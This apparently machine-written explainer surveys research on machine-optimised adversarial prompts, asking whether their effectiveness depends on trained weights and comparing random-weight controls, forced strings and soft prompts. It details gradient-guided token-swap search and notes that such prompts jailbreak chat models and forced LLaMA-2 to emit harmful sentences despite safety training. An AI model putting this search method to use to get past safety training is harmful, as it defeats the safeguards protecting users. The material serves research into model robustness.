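# Do adversarial machine-optimised prompts depend on trained weights?

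## Machine-optimised prompts, trained weights and random weights

A machine-optimised prompt is a language model input written by a search algorithm. The algorithm tries changes to the input and keeps those that make the model more likely to produce a desired output. The search doesn't reward readable English, so the result is usually a jumble of word fragments, names, punctuation and scraps of code, but it often works better than a clear request. The basic technique goes back to *HotFlip* (2017), which caused text classifiers to make mistakes by swapping single characters. Researchers have since used the technique to find which facts a model has stored and to get chatbots past their safety training (jailbreaking).

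Kervadec, Franzon and Baroni (2023), in *Unnatural language processing*, give an example from OPT-1.3b, a 1.3-billion-parameter model that Meta AI released in 2022. The task is to name the continent to which a place belongs. A sensible prompt would be "[X] belongs to the continent of [Y]", where X is the place and Y is the model's answer. The model gave more right answers with a prompt found by search, "[X] Antarctica = sequelsStationrough [Y]". Across 24 tasks from LAMA, a benchmark of simple facts, average accuracy was 28.8% with prompts written by people, 46.1% with jumbled strings found by search, and 58.0% with prompts made of free numbers instead of words.

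This is odd because training fits a model to ordinary text, and OPT-1.3b assigns these strings a tiny probability. Their average perplexity (a measure of how improbable a text is under the model) was about 30,000, compared with 400 for the human prompts.

The distribution of answers makes these results less surprising. Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, found that Antarctica is the right answer to 72% of the continent questions. A model that always answered "Antarctica" would therefore score 72%, the majority baseline for this task, and a prompt containing the word may do little more than push the model towards that answer. On BERT, an older model, the hand-written continent prompt scored only 25%, far below that baseline. But constant answers probably can't explain the whole gap. The majority baseline across all of LAMA's relations is about 22%, well below 46%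 or 58%, though it may be somewhat higher for the 24 tasks that Kervadec and colleagues kept.

Newer models show related effects. *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models* (Melamed, McCabe and Huang, 2025) found unreadable strings that work in place of ordinary prompts on 17 open models. *Spurious Prompts* (Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues, 2026) looked for readable instructions that have nothing to do with the task, such as a persona or a ritual. On Qwen3.5-27B, the best of them averaged 73.2% over seven benchmarks, against 68.0% for a prompt optimiser that could use the task's content. On a model of 0.8 billion parameters, a plain request to reason step by step still scored slightly higher. Batorski and colleagues found their prompts by trial and error, without looking inside the model, so these prompts are related to the unreadable strings but are not further examples of them.

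### What the network computes

A language model takes a text and returns the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Tokens are whole words, pieces of words or punctuation marks, and OPT-1.3b has 50,265 of them. "SequelsStationrough" looks like three tokens printed without spaces, which with "Antarctica" and the equals sign make up the five tokens that Kervadec and colleagues set the search to find.

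The network cannot calculate with words, so it first replaces each token by its embedding, a list of numbers that stands for that token. In OPT-1.3b the list has 2,048 entries. The embeddings then pass through 24 layers. Each layer mixes information between positions in the text (the operation called attention) and then transforms the result at every position separately. At the end the network gives each vocabulary item w a score z(w), and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

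P(w) = exp(z(w)) / Σ exp(z(u)), with the sum running over all items u in the vocabulary.

To get the probability of a longer text, one multiplies the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it.

The numbers inside the embeddings and layers are the network's weights. Their starting values are usually random. Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022), in *OPT*, drew them from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.006, scaled down further in the output layers. Pretraining then runs the network over a huge body of text (roughly 180 billion tokens for OPT) and adjusts the weights a little at a time, so that the token that comes next in the text gets a higher probability. Each adjustment uses the gradient, which gives, for every weight, how fast the error would grow if that weight increased slightly. Moving each weight a small step in the direction opposite to its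 gradient reduces the error.

A network with random weights has the same layers and vocabulary as its trained counterpart, and it also returns token probabilities. Li, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Are Born Biased*, fed random token sequences to untrained networks and recorded which token each network ranked first. One was a GPT-2-style network with 24 layers, 32 attention heads and a width of 2,048, the same dimensions as OPT-1.3b. With sequences of 1,024 tokens, it ranked a single token first 6.35% of the time, whereas an even spread over some 50,000 tokens would give each about 0.002%. With another random seed, it favoured a different token, at 10.20%. A small Llama-style network showed the effect only faintly, with no token above 0.1%, so the strength of the effect depends a good deal on the design. An untrained network can therefore strongly favour certain outputs, but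 this preference comes from the random draw of its weights rather than from anything it has learned.

### Searching for a token prompt

A token prompt is a machine-optimised prompt made of items from the model's vocabulary, like the Antarctica string. (Papers also call such prompts discrete or hard.) To search for one, somebody must first say in numbers what counts as a good prompt. Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024), in *Evil twins are not that evil*, use the standard measure. For a wanted output of tokens t₁ to tₘ and a prompt of tokens p₁ to pₙ, the search tries to minimise

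L = −log P(t₁, …, tₘ | p₁, …, pₙ),

the negative log-probability of the target given the prompt. If the model is certain to produce the target, L is 0, and the less likely the target, the larger L gets. Take an invented two-token target whose tokens have probabilities 0.5 and 0.1. Their product is 0.05, and L is about 3.0.

OPT's vocabulary allows about 3 × 10²³ strings of five tokens, which is too many to check. The search therefore starts from a string and improves it by swapping one token at a time, using the gradient to choose which swaps to try.

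One of the targets that Rakotonirina and colleagues set for Pythia-6.9B, an open model, was a sentence that the same model had generated earlier, as the continuation of a text about to quote a film critic: "The film is a mess, but it's a mess that's worth seeing." The prompt had ten slots. At the start of a round these hold the best string so far, and the program runs the model on it once to get L and once backwards to get the gradient. This time the gradient concerns the embeddings of the ten prompt tokens, and the weights stay as they are. Write g for the gradient at one slot, e(v) for the embedding of the token now sitting there and e(w) for that of a possible replacement. The swap should change the loss by roughly

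(e(w) − e(v)) · g,

where the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up. The more negative the result, the more promising the swap. Since e(v) is the same for every replacement at that slot, it is enough to rank the candidates by e(w) · g.

For each slot, the program keeps the 256 best-ranked tokens, which makes a shortlist of 2,560 swaps. It draws 256 of these at random and runs the model on each altered prompt to compute its true loss. The prompt with the lowest loss goes into the next round, and the search runs for at most 50 rounds.

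The true losses are needed because the gradient is only reliable for small changes, and swapping one token for another is a jump between two points in embedding space, with nothing usable between them. The swap that the gradient ranks first may make the prompt worse. The ranking still saves a lot of computation, because without it every possible swap would need a separate run of the model, as the survey *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) points out. With ten slots and a vocabulary the size of OPT's, that would be about half a million runs per round, compared with 256 plus the two passes for the gradient.

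For the film sentence, the search produced a string that includes the word "critics" and ends with an opening quotation mark, where a quotation from a review might begin. So the strings aren't pure noise. Rakotonirina and colleagues found that the last token usually has a natural link like this to the output, while about a fifth of the tokens don't affect the output. *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs* (2025) reports that models fine-tuned on instructions rewritten as unnatural text do about as well as models fine-tuned on the normal versions. Rakotonirina and colleagues discarded every search that failed to produce the exact sentence, so their collection, which includes the film example, doesn't show how often the search fails.

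The search that produced the Antarctica string is an older relative of this one. *AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020) looks for one prompt that works for all facts of a kind, so its loss covers many examples (Paris and Europe, say) rather than one fixed sentence. The search starts with placeholder tokens and works on one slot at a time. It uses the gradient from one batch of facts to pick candidates, and a separate batch to choose among them. The final score comes from facts the search never uses, so a prompt gets no credit for facts it was fitted to, but it can still benefit if some answers are much more common than others. Shin and colleagues also barred proper nouns and known answers from the prompt, so that the search could not write a common answer into it. That filter would have rejected a string containing "Antarctica". They admit that the method is sometimes brittle,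 since it only ever takes the best next swap and can get stuck.

### Searching for a vector prompt

A language model first converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers called its embedding. A vector prompt, also called a continuous or soft prompt, consists of vectors fed directly into the model instead of tokens. These vectors need not match any token's embedding, so nobody could type such a prompt into a chat window, and using one requires access to the inside of the model. For OPT-1.3b, a prompt of five vectors contains 10,240 numbers, each free to take any value.

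Zhong and colleagues call their method for finding them OptiPrompt, and it is the one that Kervadec and colleagues used for the 58.0%. The prompt for a relation consists of the subject's name, then the vectors, then the place for the answer. The vectors start out random, or as the embeddings of a hand-written prompt. The program takes a batch of 16 facts, computes the average negative log-probability of the right answers, and works out its gradient with respect to the vectors. Then it moves every vector v a small step downhill:

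v ← v − η · (gradient of the loss at v),

where η is the step size. OptiPrompt uses Adam, a refinement of this rule which adapts the step for each number separately, with a step-size setting of 0.003. It goes through the training facts ten times. With 800 facts in batches of 16, that makes 500 steps, and the model's own weights do not change in any of them.

Each step in the search for a vector prompt goes a short way in the direction the gradient indicates, and gradients are most reliable over short distances. The search doesn't need to shortlist tokens or jump to a distant one. The space is also strictly larger, since every token prompt is a vector prompt whose vectors are token embeddings. The best vector prompt therefore never has a higher loss than the best token prompt of the same length, and in practice the search tends to find good prompts faster. On BERT, Zhong and colleagues raised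 accuracy on LAMA from 42.2% with AutoPrompt's strings to 47.6% with five vectors, and to 48.6% when they started from hand-written prompts. Some of that gain may come from the training facts and not from BERT. BERT's embeddings have 768 entries, so five vectors contain 3,840 adjustable numbers, which can store a fair amount of information about which answers are common.

### Would the search work on an untrained network?

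Neither search needs trained weights to run. A network with random weights also has embeddings and gradients, so one can search for the prompt that makes "Europe" most probable, just as one can with OPT-1.3b. That search may or may not succeed. The direct test is a random-weight control, which means running the same prompt search on a randomly initialised, untrained network of the same architecture.

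Kervadec and colleagues attribute the effectiveness of these prompts to "unforeseen side effects of pre-training". Part of their evidence is a control of this kind, in which token prompts on untrained copies of OPT-1.3b nearly always scored zero. This is only a partial answer, because vectors have much more freedom than tokens and naming the right continent is a very different task from producing one fixed word.

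The answer affects how to make models more robust. If the search succeeds only on trained networks, then training created the weakness and different training might remove it. One could examine the training data, for instance the rare tokens that, according to Melamed and colleagues, appear more often in optimised prompts than in normal ones and may have had too little training. One could also add optimised prompts to the training data with the correct responses, as *HotFlip* proposed for classifiers. If the search succeeds just as easily on an untrained network, cleaner data alone will not help much. The weakness would then come from the architecture, a function with thousands of adjustable inputs and a gradient that shows how to change them, and a defence would have to limit what can reach those inputs or change the design. Both explanations could also be true, for different kinds of prompt.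 Free vectors pose little risk to a company that accepts only typed text, but anyone who publishes a model's weights has to take them into account.

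## Choosing what the prompt must make the model do

The choice of target determines what a random-weight control can show. A search algorithm does much the same thing whether the target is naming the right continent or reproducing the sentence about the messy film, since in both cases it raises the probability of certain tokens. But naming the right continent requires far more of the network than reproducing the sentence.

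### Correct answers, forced strings and broken refusals

In the continent task, the prompt has to make the network answer correctly for places that the search never used, such as "Europe" for Paris and "Africa" for Nairobi. A five-token prompt can't encode the continents of hundreds of places, and random weights don't contain that information. An untrained network will therefore almost certainly do no better than the majority baseline. Such a failure would confirm that models learn facts from their training data, which is already well established, but it would be weak evidence about how easily a searched prompt can control the output.

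A network needs no knowledge to produce a forced string (an exact output text, fixed in advance). The loss already contains the text, so the network only has to react to its input in a way that the search can exploit. For this target, "it depends on training" means that training made the network easier to steer. That could turn out to be true or false, so forced strings are the more informative target.

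Jailbreaks can't be used to compare trained networks with random ones. A jailbreak prompt works if it makes a chatbot do something its safety training taught it to refuse. A network with random weights responds to harmful and harmless requests with the same gibberish, so it has no refusals to overcome and a jailbreak can neither succeed nor fail. Jailbreaks therefore depend on training by definition, but this doesn't help to locate the weakness.

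Researchers can still compare trained and random weights on one part of many jailbreaks. Automated attacks often search for a prompt that forces a short, agreeable opening, then rely on the model to continue in the same spirit. Jiang and Haghtalab (2025), in *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, write such an output as ab, where a is the opening the attacker already knows and b is the new content. Researchers can measure how hard it is to force a on both kinds of weights, but they can't make the same comparison for b, because only a trained model can follow the opening with meaningful content.

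### A counting example

When a search fails, there may be no prompt that produces the target, or there may be many that the search missed. A simple model shows how different these two cases can be.

Suppose that an untrained network worked like a lottery. For every prompt, every fact and every position in the output, it draws a token uniformly from the vocabulary, independently of all other draws. With OPT's 50,265 tokens and five prompt positions, there are about 3.2 × 10²³ prompts. Take 1,000 facts with one-token answers. A typical prompt gets 0.02 of them right, and the expected number of prompts that get exactly k right is roughly

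50,265⁵ × C(1000, k) / 50,265ᵏ,

where C(1000, k) is the number of ways to pick k facts out of 1,000. This comes to about 400 prompts for k = 9, 0.8 for k = 10 and 0.001 for k = 11. The best of all 3.2 × 10²³ prompts would therefore get only 9 or 10 facts right. Longer prompts don't help much. Ten positions would raise the best score to about 18, and matching the 46% that token prompts reached on OPT-1.3b would take some 400 positions. On a lottery network, then, a better search for factual prompts would be wasted effort, since there is nothing to find.

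With a forced string, by contrast, a search can fail even when millions of prompts would work. With n prompt positions and a target of m tokens, the expected number of working prompts is 50,265ⁿ⁻ᵐ. Rakotonirina and colleagues used ten positions, and their targets averaged 8.4 tokens. For a target of that length, about 33 million prompts should work (keeping OPT's vocabulary, which is close in size to that of the model they used). But there are 10⁴⁷ possible prompts, so only one in 3 × 10³⁹ works. Fifty rounds of 256 candidates make 12,800 tries. If these were blind draws, the chance of hitting a working prompt would be about 4 × 10⁻³⁶, so the search would fail, just as it does for the facts.

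Working prompts almost disappear once the target is longer than the prompt, a sharp threshold that the average length doesn't show. The film sentence has about 16 tokens. On a lottery network, the expected number of ten-token prompts that produce it is 6 × 10⁻²⁹, but the search found one on Pythia-6.9B.

Part of this argument also holds for real networks. If a network always outputs its top-ranked token, each prompt leads to one output, so there can't be more outputs than prompts. Random initialisation also favours no word over another, because it draws every embedding from the same distribution. In an untrained network, the film sentence is therefore no more likely to have a ten-token prompt that produces it than any other string with the same pattern of repeated tokens. There are so many such strings that the chance that such a prompt exists is below one in 10¹⁴. Training can't raise the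 limit on the number of outputs, but it can change which outputs ten-token prompts produce, and in a model trained on English, many of them are evidently English.

Success with this sentence and prompt length therefore depends on training, which is clear without running the control. It is still an open question whether success depends on training when the target is shorter than the prompt.

### Where real untrained networks differ from a lottery

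Untrained transformers don't draw their outputs uniformly, and Li and colleagues measured some that strongly favour certain tokens. Forcing a string of those tokens should be much easier than it would be if outputs were uniform, and forcing a string without them should be harder.

The outputs for different facts aren't independent either. Two inputs in the continent task share the same prompt and differ only in the place name, so an untrained network may well give the same token for both. Scoring 72% on the continents would take hundreds of separate lucky draws in the lottery, but a network that hardly reacts to the place name could do it with one prompt that makes "Antarctica" the top answer. The limit of 9 or 10 facts in 1,000 therefore doesn't apply to real random weights, and a score well above it needn't involve any knowledge.

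Successive output tokens also influence each other. Each layer of a transformer adds its result to its input, so much of the input at each position reappears in the output there. Jiang and Haghtalab prove that, as a result, when a network receives its own raw output vector as the next input, the following output always stays within a fixed distance of the previous one. Some pairs of outputs are therefore impossible whatever the prompt. Language models turn the output into a token before feeding it back, so the theorem doesn't cover them. But it suggests that an untrained network might tend to repeat itself, in which case a sentence of mostly different words would be harder to force than the counting implies.

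The remaining difference between a real network and a lottery makes the search easier. A real network's loss depends smoothly on the embeddings, and a token swap that makes the target somewhat more probable gives the next round a better starting point. In a lottery, changing one token of the prompt produces a completely new draw, so a near miss doesn't help the search.

The gradient also lets the program rank about 25 million swaps over 50 rounds, but the number of swaps alone would achieve very little, since 25 million blind draws would have only about a 10⁻³² chance of finding a prompt for the 8.4-token target. The search does better than blind draws if it can keep a small gain and build on it. We can't tell from these counts whether small gains on an untrained network add up to a complete string or stop after a token or two.

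### Vector prompts that must exist

For free vectors, mathematics settles more of the existence question. In GPT-style networks, each step takes its input x, rescales it to a standard size (layer normalisation, or LN), computes something from the result and adds this to x:

g(x) = x + f(LN(x)).

Since the rescaled vector has a limited size, f can never add more than some fixed amount M. Now pick any output y. Jiang and Haghtalab look for an input x with g(x) = y, which is the same as

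x = y − f(LN(x)).

The right-hand side lies within a distance M of y for every x, so it maps a large enough ball into itself. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a continuous map of a ball into itself leaves at least one point unmoved, and that point is the input they want. Working backwards through the network in this way, they conclude that for almost every setting of the weights, whatever output of the final layer is chosen, some input vectors produce it.

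The proof uses only normalisation, addition and continuity, which a network has before training. For a one-token target, this nearly settles the existence question for random weights. A final-layer output that points along the embedding of "Europe" makes "Europe" the top-ranked token, provided that this embedding has a larger dot product with itself than with any other token's embedding. This is almost always true of random embeddings. When embeddings have 2,048 entries, the dot product of one with itself is about 45 times the typical size of its dot product with another.

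Trained models may be less certain than untrained ones to be able to output every token, because training can arrange the embeddings so that some token never scores highest. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) discusses this problem but considers it reasonable to assume that language models can output every token.

The theorem lets one choose a vector at every position and read all the outputs at once. Jiang and Haghtalab used this method to make GPT-2 produce a 37-word sentence from a 2025 newspaper article, years after the model's training had ended. To produce a longer target like this, a vector prompt has only a few vectors at the start, and each output token then becomes part of the next input. Jiang and Haghtalab say their results don't carry over to that kind of generation.

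The theorem also doesn't provide a way to find the vectors, and the search may be intractable in the worst case. Jiang and Haghtalab reply that jailbreaks are so common that computation can't be much of an obstacle in practice. That may be right for trained models, but all those jailbreaks come from trained models, so they aren't evidence about how hard the search is with random weights.

### Forcing text with token prompts

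In *Talking Nonsense*, Cherepanova and Zou (2024) searched for 20-token prompts that would make trained chat models output specific target texts. They tested four models from 2023, the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA-2 and Vicuna. The 800 targets came in equal parts from Wikipedia, news headlines, company emails and a collection of harmful sentences. A prompt succeeded if the output contained the exact target when the model always chose its top-ranked token. On the Wikipedia sentences, the search succeeded for 66% of targets with Vicuna-7B and 40% with LLaMA-2-7B.

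Longer targets were much harder to produce. Targets of up to ten tokens worked in 91% of cases on Vicuna-7B and 71% on LLaMA-2-7B, but above 22 tokens the rates fell below 20% and 10% respectively. Cherepanova and Zou suggest that the prompt mainly controls the first few tokens, after which the model relies more on what it has just written. Longer prompts worked better, as one would expect from the counting example. Increasing the prompt from 20 tokens to 30 raised LLaMA-2-7B's success rate on the Wikipedia sentences from 40% to 67%.

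The evidence that a target's perplexity affects how easily a prompt can force it is weaker. The two collections with the lowest average perplexity, Wikipedia and the harmful sentences, were also the easiest to force. But the comparison covers only four collections, which may differ in other ways, and there was no clear trend among individual targets.

A more extreme test used random tokens as targets, and the search succeeded less than 3% of the time. Working prompts probably existed for the shorter targets, because a chat model can usually repeat a short string when asked, and 20 positions leave room for a request and a dozen or so tokens to copy. But a search of 1,000 rounds failed to find them. If a search can miss a working prompt on a trained model, a failed search on random weights can't prove that no prompt exists.

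The successful prompts also show signs of the model's training. Those for Wikipedia sentences often included the token "wiki", which never occurs in the targets, so the search seems to have found an association that the model learned from its data. Cherepanova and Zou also used 60 statements about Harry Potter as targets for a version of LLaMA-2-7B that other researchers had trained to forget the books. The success rate fell from 66% on the original model to 36% on this version. It is evidently easier to find a prompt that produces a text when the model is already inclined to produce it.

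Optimised prompts made LLaMA-2-7B produce 55% of the harmful sentences, a higher share than for any other collection, although its developers had trained it to avoid such content. That training taught the model to decline recognisable requests, but it seems to have done little to stop an unreadable prompt from forcing a particular string. Here, even within one trained model, breaking a refusal and forcing a string are different tasks.

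### Forcing text with a single vector

Free vectors are far stronger. In *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025) searched for vector prompts that make Llama chat models of 7 and 8 billion parameters output exact strings of random letters, digits and symbols. A single vector could force over 150 characters, and ten vectors over 400. (The paper's introduction calls these tokens, but the experiment counted characters.) At each length they report, the search succeeded for all five strings they tried, though some runs got stuck and had to be restarted with a new random seed, up to ten times for one string. They stopped at 400 characters because of their computing budget, so the true limit may be higher.

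A token can hold far less information than a vector. A string of 150 characters, each one of 94 possibilities, contains about 980 bits of information. One token from LLaMA-2's vocabulary of 32,000 carries 15 bits, so a token prompt would need at least 66 positions to specify one such string. One vector for the same model has 4,096 entries, which at 16 bits each can hold over 65,000 bits.

A random string of 150 characters has practically no chance of occurring in the training data, so the text must come from the vector. Chen and colleagues reached the same conclusion with ordinary language, using questions and answers about invented authors. A Llama-2 model that had never seen this material needed 3.07 vectors on average to produce the answers, and a copy trained on it needed 2.95. Trained copies that had then "unlearned" it needed between 3.06 and 3.40. The differences weren't statistically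 significant. However, the program doubled the number of vectors after each failure, so this coarse measure could have missed a small effect of familiarity. Even so, the result differs sharply from the Harry Potter result for token prompts.

Using free vectors to make a model output a text therefore doesn't show that the text was in its training data. Training may still be necessary, because even a model that was never trained on the text has to read a long message out of one vector, in the right order, while tracking its position in the message. Pretraining may well produce this ability, since learning to predict text trains a network to attend to earlier positions and use the information there.

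Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues provide evidence for both halves of this in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again* (2025). They stored text in one vector and counted how many tokens a model could recover with over 99% accuracy when given the correct preceding tokens each time. For sequences of random English words, the limit ranged from 65 tokens on the smallest Pythia model to 792 on Llama-3.1-8B. The limit was higher for text from books, at up to 1,568 tokens.

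But the vector itself contributed about the same in both cases. On Llama-3.1-8B it reduced the model's total uncertainty about the text by 4,866 units for books and 4,541 for random words. The model's knowledge of English accounts for the extra length, and Kuratov and colleagues conclude that the vector's capacity doesn't depend on that knowledge.

However, the amount a vector can usefully hold varies between models. Pythia-1.4B and the newer Llama-3.2-1B both use vectors of 2,048 numbers, yet the limit for random words was 139 tokens on Pythia and 316 on Llama. Kuratov and colleagues attribute such gaps to the quality of pretraining, in which they include improvements in architecture. Since the two models differ in data, design and vocabulary, comparing them can't isolate the effect of training, but comparing either model with an untrained copy of itself could.

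Researchers have steered untrained networks with vectors towards other goals, but nobody appears to have published a search for prompts, made of either tokens or vectors, that make a network with random weights output an exact string. Such a test would need little compute by current standards. Its targets could be ordinary sentences and the same tokens in random order. On random weights both should be about equally hard to force, since an untrained network has learned nothing about English. On trained weights the sentences should be easier, and the size of that gap would show how much the model's knowledge of language helps. If the scrambled strings were also much easier to force on trained weights than on random ones, training would have made the network more steerable in general, even towards text unlike anything it learned.

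## Searching for factual prompts on random weights

The published random-weight controls use factual tasks. They are still informative about steering because part of a prompt's score can come from making the network give the same common answer to every question, which is much like forcing it to output a one-word string.

### The control on OPT-1.3b

Kervadec and colleagues report the most direct test in a footnote. They drew three sets of random weights for OPT-1.3b and ran AutoPrompt and OptiPrompt on each, with the settings from their main experiments. AutoPrompt's token prompts scored 0% in nearly all cases, and OptiPrompt's vector prompts at best produced a task's most common answer. Kervadec and colleagues conclude that a model needs training before effective prompts of this kind can arise.

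The trained network averaged 46.1% for tokens, 58.0% for vectors and 28.8% for human prompts. A smaller trained model, OPT-350m, had similar averages (43.4%, 54.9% and 29.5%).

These averages leave out some of the trained networks' failures. LAMA has 41 relations, such as "continent", "manufacturer" and "native language", each treated as a separate task. Kervadec and colleagues ran each search ten times per task, from different random starting points. They kept a task only if each of the three kinds of prompt had at least one example above 10% accuracy, then dropped any individual prompts that weren't above 10%. For OPT-1.3b this left 24 tasks, with an average of 8.9 token prompts and all ten vector prompts in each. Hardly any token prompt from the random networks would have passed this filter, so the 46.1% and the 0% aren't strictly comparable.

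The filter can't explain the contrast, though. Even if every prompt had scored zero on the 17 tasks that dropped out, the averages over all 41 tasks would be about 17% for human prompts, 27% for tokens and 34% for vectors. Counting the rejected token prompts would take off a few more points. The true figures are probably higher, since a task also dropped out if only the human prompts failed on it.

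Kervadec and colleagues report this result in a footnote and give no scores for individual tasks, so we can't tell which token prompts scored above zero, or whether the vector prompts produced the majority answer on most tasks or on only two or three.

They also don't show how the loss changed during the searches. Accuracy counts only the top-ranked token, so on an untrained network a prompt might raise the probability of "Antarctica" from one in 50,000 to one in 100 and still score zero because another token is more likely. A score of 0% is therefore possible whether the loss fell steadily or stayed flat. A steady fall would mean that the search was making progress and might have succeeded with more rounds or more tokens, while a flat loss would mean that it wasn't making the answer any more likely.

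The settings came from work on trained networks. Gradients can be much larger or smaller on random weights, so a step size that suits a trained network may not suit an untrained one, and a fair comparison would retune it. The footnote therefore establishes only that a token search that works on trained OPT-1.3b almost always fails when run in the same way on untrained copies.

### What a prompt can learn from its own training facts

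An untrained network stores no facts, so if a vector prompt gets some of them right, the information must have come from the facts used in the search. The test uses a separate set of facts. For some time researchers assumed that this kept the search facts from helping on the test, since knowing that Dante was born in Florence shouldn't help anyone guess where John Donne was born. Zhong and colleagues tested the assumption with two simple programs that contain no language model.

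The first program finds the most frequent answer among the training facts of a relation and gives it to every test question. It scores 17.3% on average over LAMA's relations. (The majority baseline of 22% mentioned earlier is higher, apparently because it takes the most frequent answer from the test facts themselves.)

The second program, a Naive Bayes classifier, also looks at the subject's name. For a name made of tokens w₁ to wₖ, it gives each possible answer o the score

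P(o) × P(w₁ | o) × … × P(wₖ | o),

and chooses the answer with the highest score. P(o) is the share of training facts that have the answer o, and P(w | o) is how common the token w is in the names that go with this answer. The program adds one to every count, so that a single unfamiliar token doesn't reduce a score to zero.

In an invented set of 800 training facts about manufacturers, 80 have the answer Honda and 20 have the answer BMW, so Honda starts with a fourfold lead. The program must then predict who makes the BMW E9. If the token "BMW" occurs once in each of the 20 BMW names and in none of the Honda names, the adjusted counts are 21 for BMW and 1 for Honda. This favours BMW by a factor of about 21, which outweighs Honda's lead, so the program gets the answer right using only counts from the training facts.

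This works well on the real data. For "manufacturer", the most frequent answer scores 8.9% and Naive Bayes scores 62.0%. For "member of", Naive Bayes raises the score from 2.2% to 59.6% by learning that anything with "football" in its name probably belongs to FIFA. It has obvious limits. For example, it attributes the Porsche Cayenne to Honda. It averages 24.6% over all relations.

The two baselines limit how much of OPT's success such regularities could explain. Giving the most frequent training answer scored an average of 17.3% over 41 relations, or 709 points in total. Even if all of these points came from the 24 tasks that Kervadec and colleagues kept, this baseline would average no more than 30% on those tasks. The same reasoning gives at most 42% for Naive Bayes. Both limits assume that the two teams tested on the same facts. Vector prompts on trained OPT-1.3b, at 58.0%, are well above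 both limits. Token prompts, at 46.1%, are only a little above the Naive Bayes limit, and the 10% filter raised their average. But the limits are generous, since the dropped tasks must have had some predictable answers too.

A prompt can pick up these regularities because the search adjusts its vectors in whatever way lowers the loss. If 11 of the 16 answers in a batch are "Antarctica", those 11 facts move the vectors in roughly the same direction, towards a higher score for that word whatever the place. The changes that would help with Paris or Nairobi differ and partly cancel out. The search therefore finds the common answer most easily. To use the names as well, the prompt has to make the network respond differently to different names, which is harder to do with a handful of vectors.

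Even readable prompts can pick up such regularities. LPAQA is a collection of English prompts produced by mining text and paraphrasing, then selected for their accuracy on training facts. For the relation "position held", the standard human prompt is "[X] has the position of [Y]", and the LPAQA version only adds the word "a" before the answer. This raises the share of people in the test for whom BERT answers "bishop" from 9.5% to 50.9%. "Bishop" is the correct answer for 27.3% of them.

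### The controls on BERT

Zhong and colleagues then ran three controls to test how far optimised prompts exploit these regularities. They used BERT, a 2018 model that fills in a blank using the text on both sides of it.

One control used by Zhong and colleagues searches for prompts on a network with random weights, so any right answer must come from the training facts. They worried that an untrained network might be hard to search, in which case the control would underestimate what a prompt can learn. They therefore added a second control, which keeps BERT's trained layers but replaces its embeddings with random ones. BERT also uses these embeddings to score possible answers, so the scores lose their learned meaning too. The third control skips prompt search and fine-tunes all the weights of a re-initialised BERT on the training facts, to estimate how much those facts reveal about the right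 answers.

Averaged over the 41 relations, vector prompts scored 16.6% when all the weights were random and 20.3% when only the embeddings were random. Token prompts scored 0.0% and 4.0% in the same two settings. Fine-tuning from these random starting points scored highest, at 21.0% and 25.8%. On trained BERT, token prompts scored 42.2% and vector prompts up to 48.6%.

Token prompts scored zero on every relation, with 1,000 rounds of search for each. Blind guessing would do about as well, getting only one or two of LAMA's 34,039 facts right, because there are tens of thousands of possible answers.

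The vector prompts, by contrast, scored 16.6%, close to the 17.3% possible from always giving the most frequent training answer. About 15.9 of the 16.6 points came from that answer. In most relations where repeating one word would improve the score, the search found vectors that made the untrained network repeat it.

Most of the remaining 0.7 points come from a single relation, the languages a person speaks. The prompt gets 25.3% right on this relation, and the most frequent answer accounts for only 7.3 of those points. The network answers "English" for some people and "French" for others. Zhong and colleagues can't tell whether these answers follow a real link between names and languages or just divide the people in roughly the right proportions. But the network is deterministic, so the name must affect the answer somehow, which means that a random network with a vector prompt doesn't always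 ignore the question.

The table gives BERT's accuracy on individual relations, in per cent, from the results of Zhong and colleagues. These figures show what each control leaves in the network.

| Relation | Token prompt, trained | Vector prompt, trained | Vector prompt, random embeddings | Vector prompt, random weights | Fine-tuned from random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continent | 78.6 | 86.3 | 72.3 | 72.3 | 72.3 |
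| Manufacturer | 87.5 | 87.3 | 8.9 | 8.9 | 70.2 |
| Member of | 64.0 | 64.0 | 45.8 | 2.2 | 56.4 |
| Applies to jurisdiction | 80.5 | 85.2 | 42.8 | 9.6 | 9.7 |
| Languages spoken | 71.5 | 76.1 | 27.7 | 25.3 | 28.2 |
| Capital | 59.7 | 61.3 | 11.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

For "manufacturer", fine-tuning the random network reaches 70.2%, so the names contain plenty of usable clues. The vector prompt on the same kind of network stays at 8.9%, exactly what always giving the most frequent answer would score. The prompt can make random layers produce a chosen word, but getting them to connect BMW cars with BMW requires changing the layers themselves.

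For "applies to jurisdiction", the task is to name, for example, the place where the office of Governor of Tasmania has its authority, and the answer is often in the name. A vector prompt gets 42.8% of these right when only the embeddings are random, but 9.6% when all the weights are. Fine-tuning from random weights gets 9.7%. Probably BERT's trained layers can copy a word from the input into the blank, whatever its embedding, and the prompt triggers this copying. A few hundred training facts don't seem to be enough to teach a random model to copy. Copying may also explain the 11.8% for capitals, some of which share their name with the place, as Sarajevo does with Sarajevo Canton.

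If this is right, the network with random embeddings has lost information about particular words but keeps general abilities from pretraining that a prompt can use. Its scores therefore reflect both what the prompt learned from the training facts and what the layers learned in pretraining. Separating the two requires the fully random network, which has no pretrained weights.

Zhong and colleagues found the same pattern when they repeated the random-weight control on a larger BERT and on two models from 2019, RoBERTa and ALBERT. They used only facts whose answer was a single token for every model. Across the four models, including the original BERT, vector prompts scored between 44.6% and 52.7% on trained weights and between 16.9% and 19.9% on random ones. Token prompts scored between 33.2% and 44.6% on trained weights and at most 0.1% on random ones.

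The control also helps compare trained models. With vector prompts, the larger BERT scored 52.7% and the smaller one 50.8%. On random weights the larger one did slightly worse, 19.3% against 19.9%, so its lead doesn't seem to come from a bigger network being better at absorbing the training facts. Zhong and colleagues therefore think the larger model may store 1 or 2% more of LAMA's facts.

### The continent task

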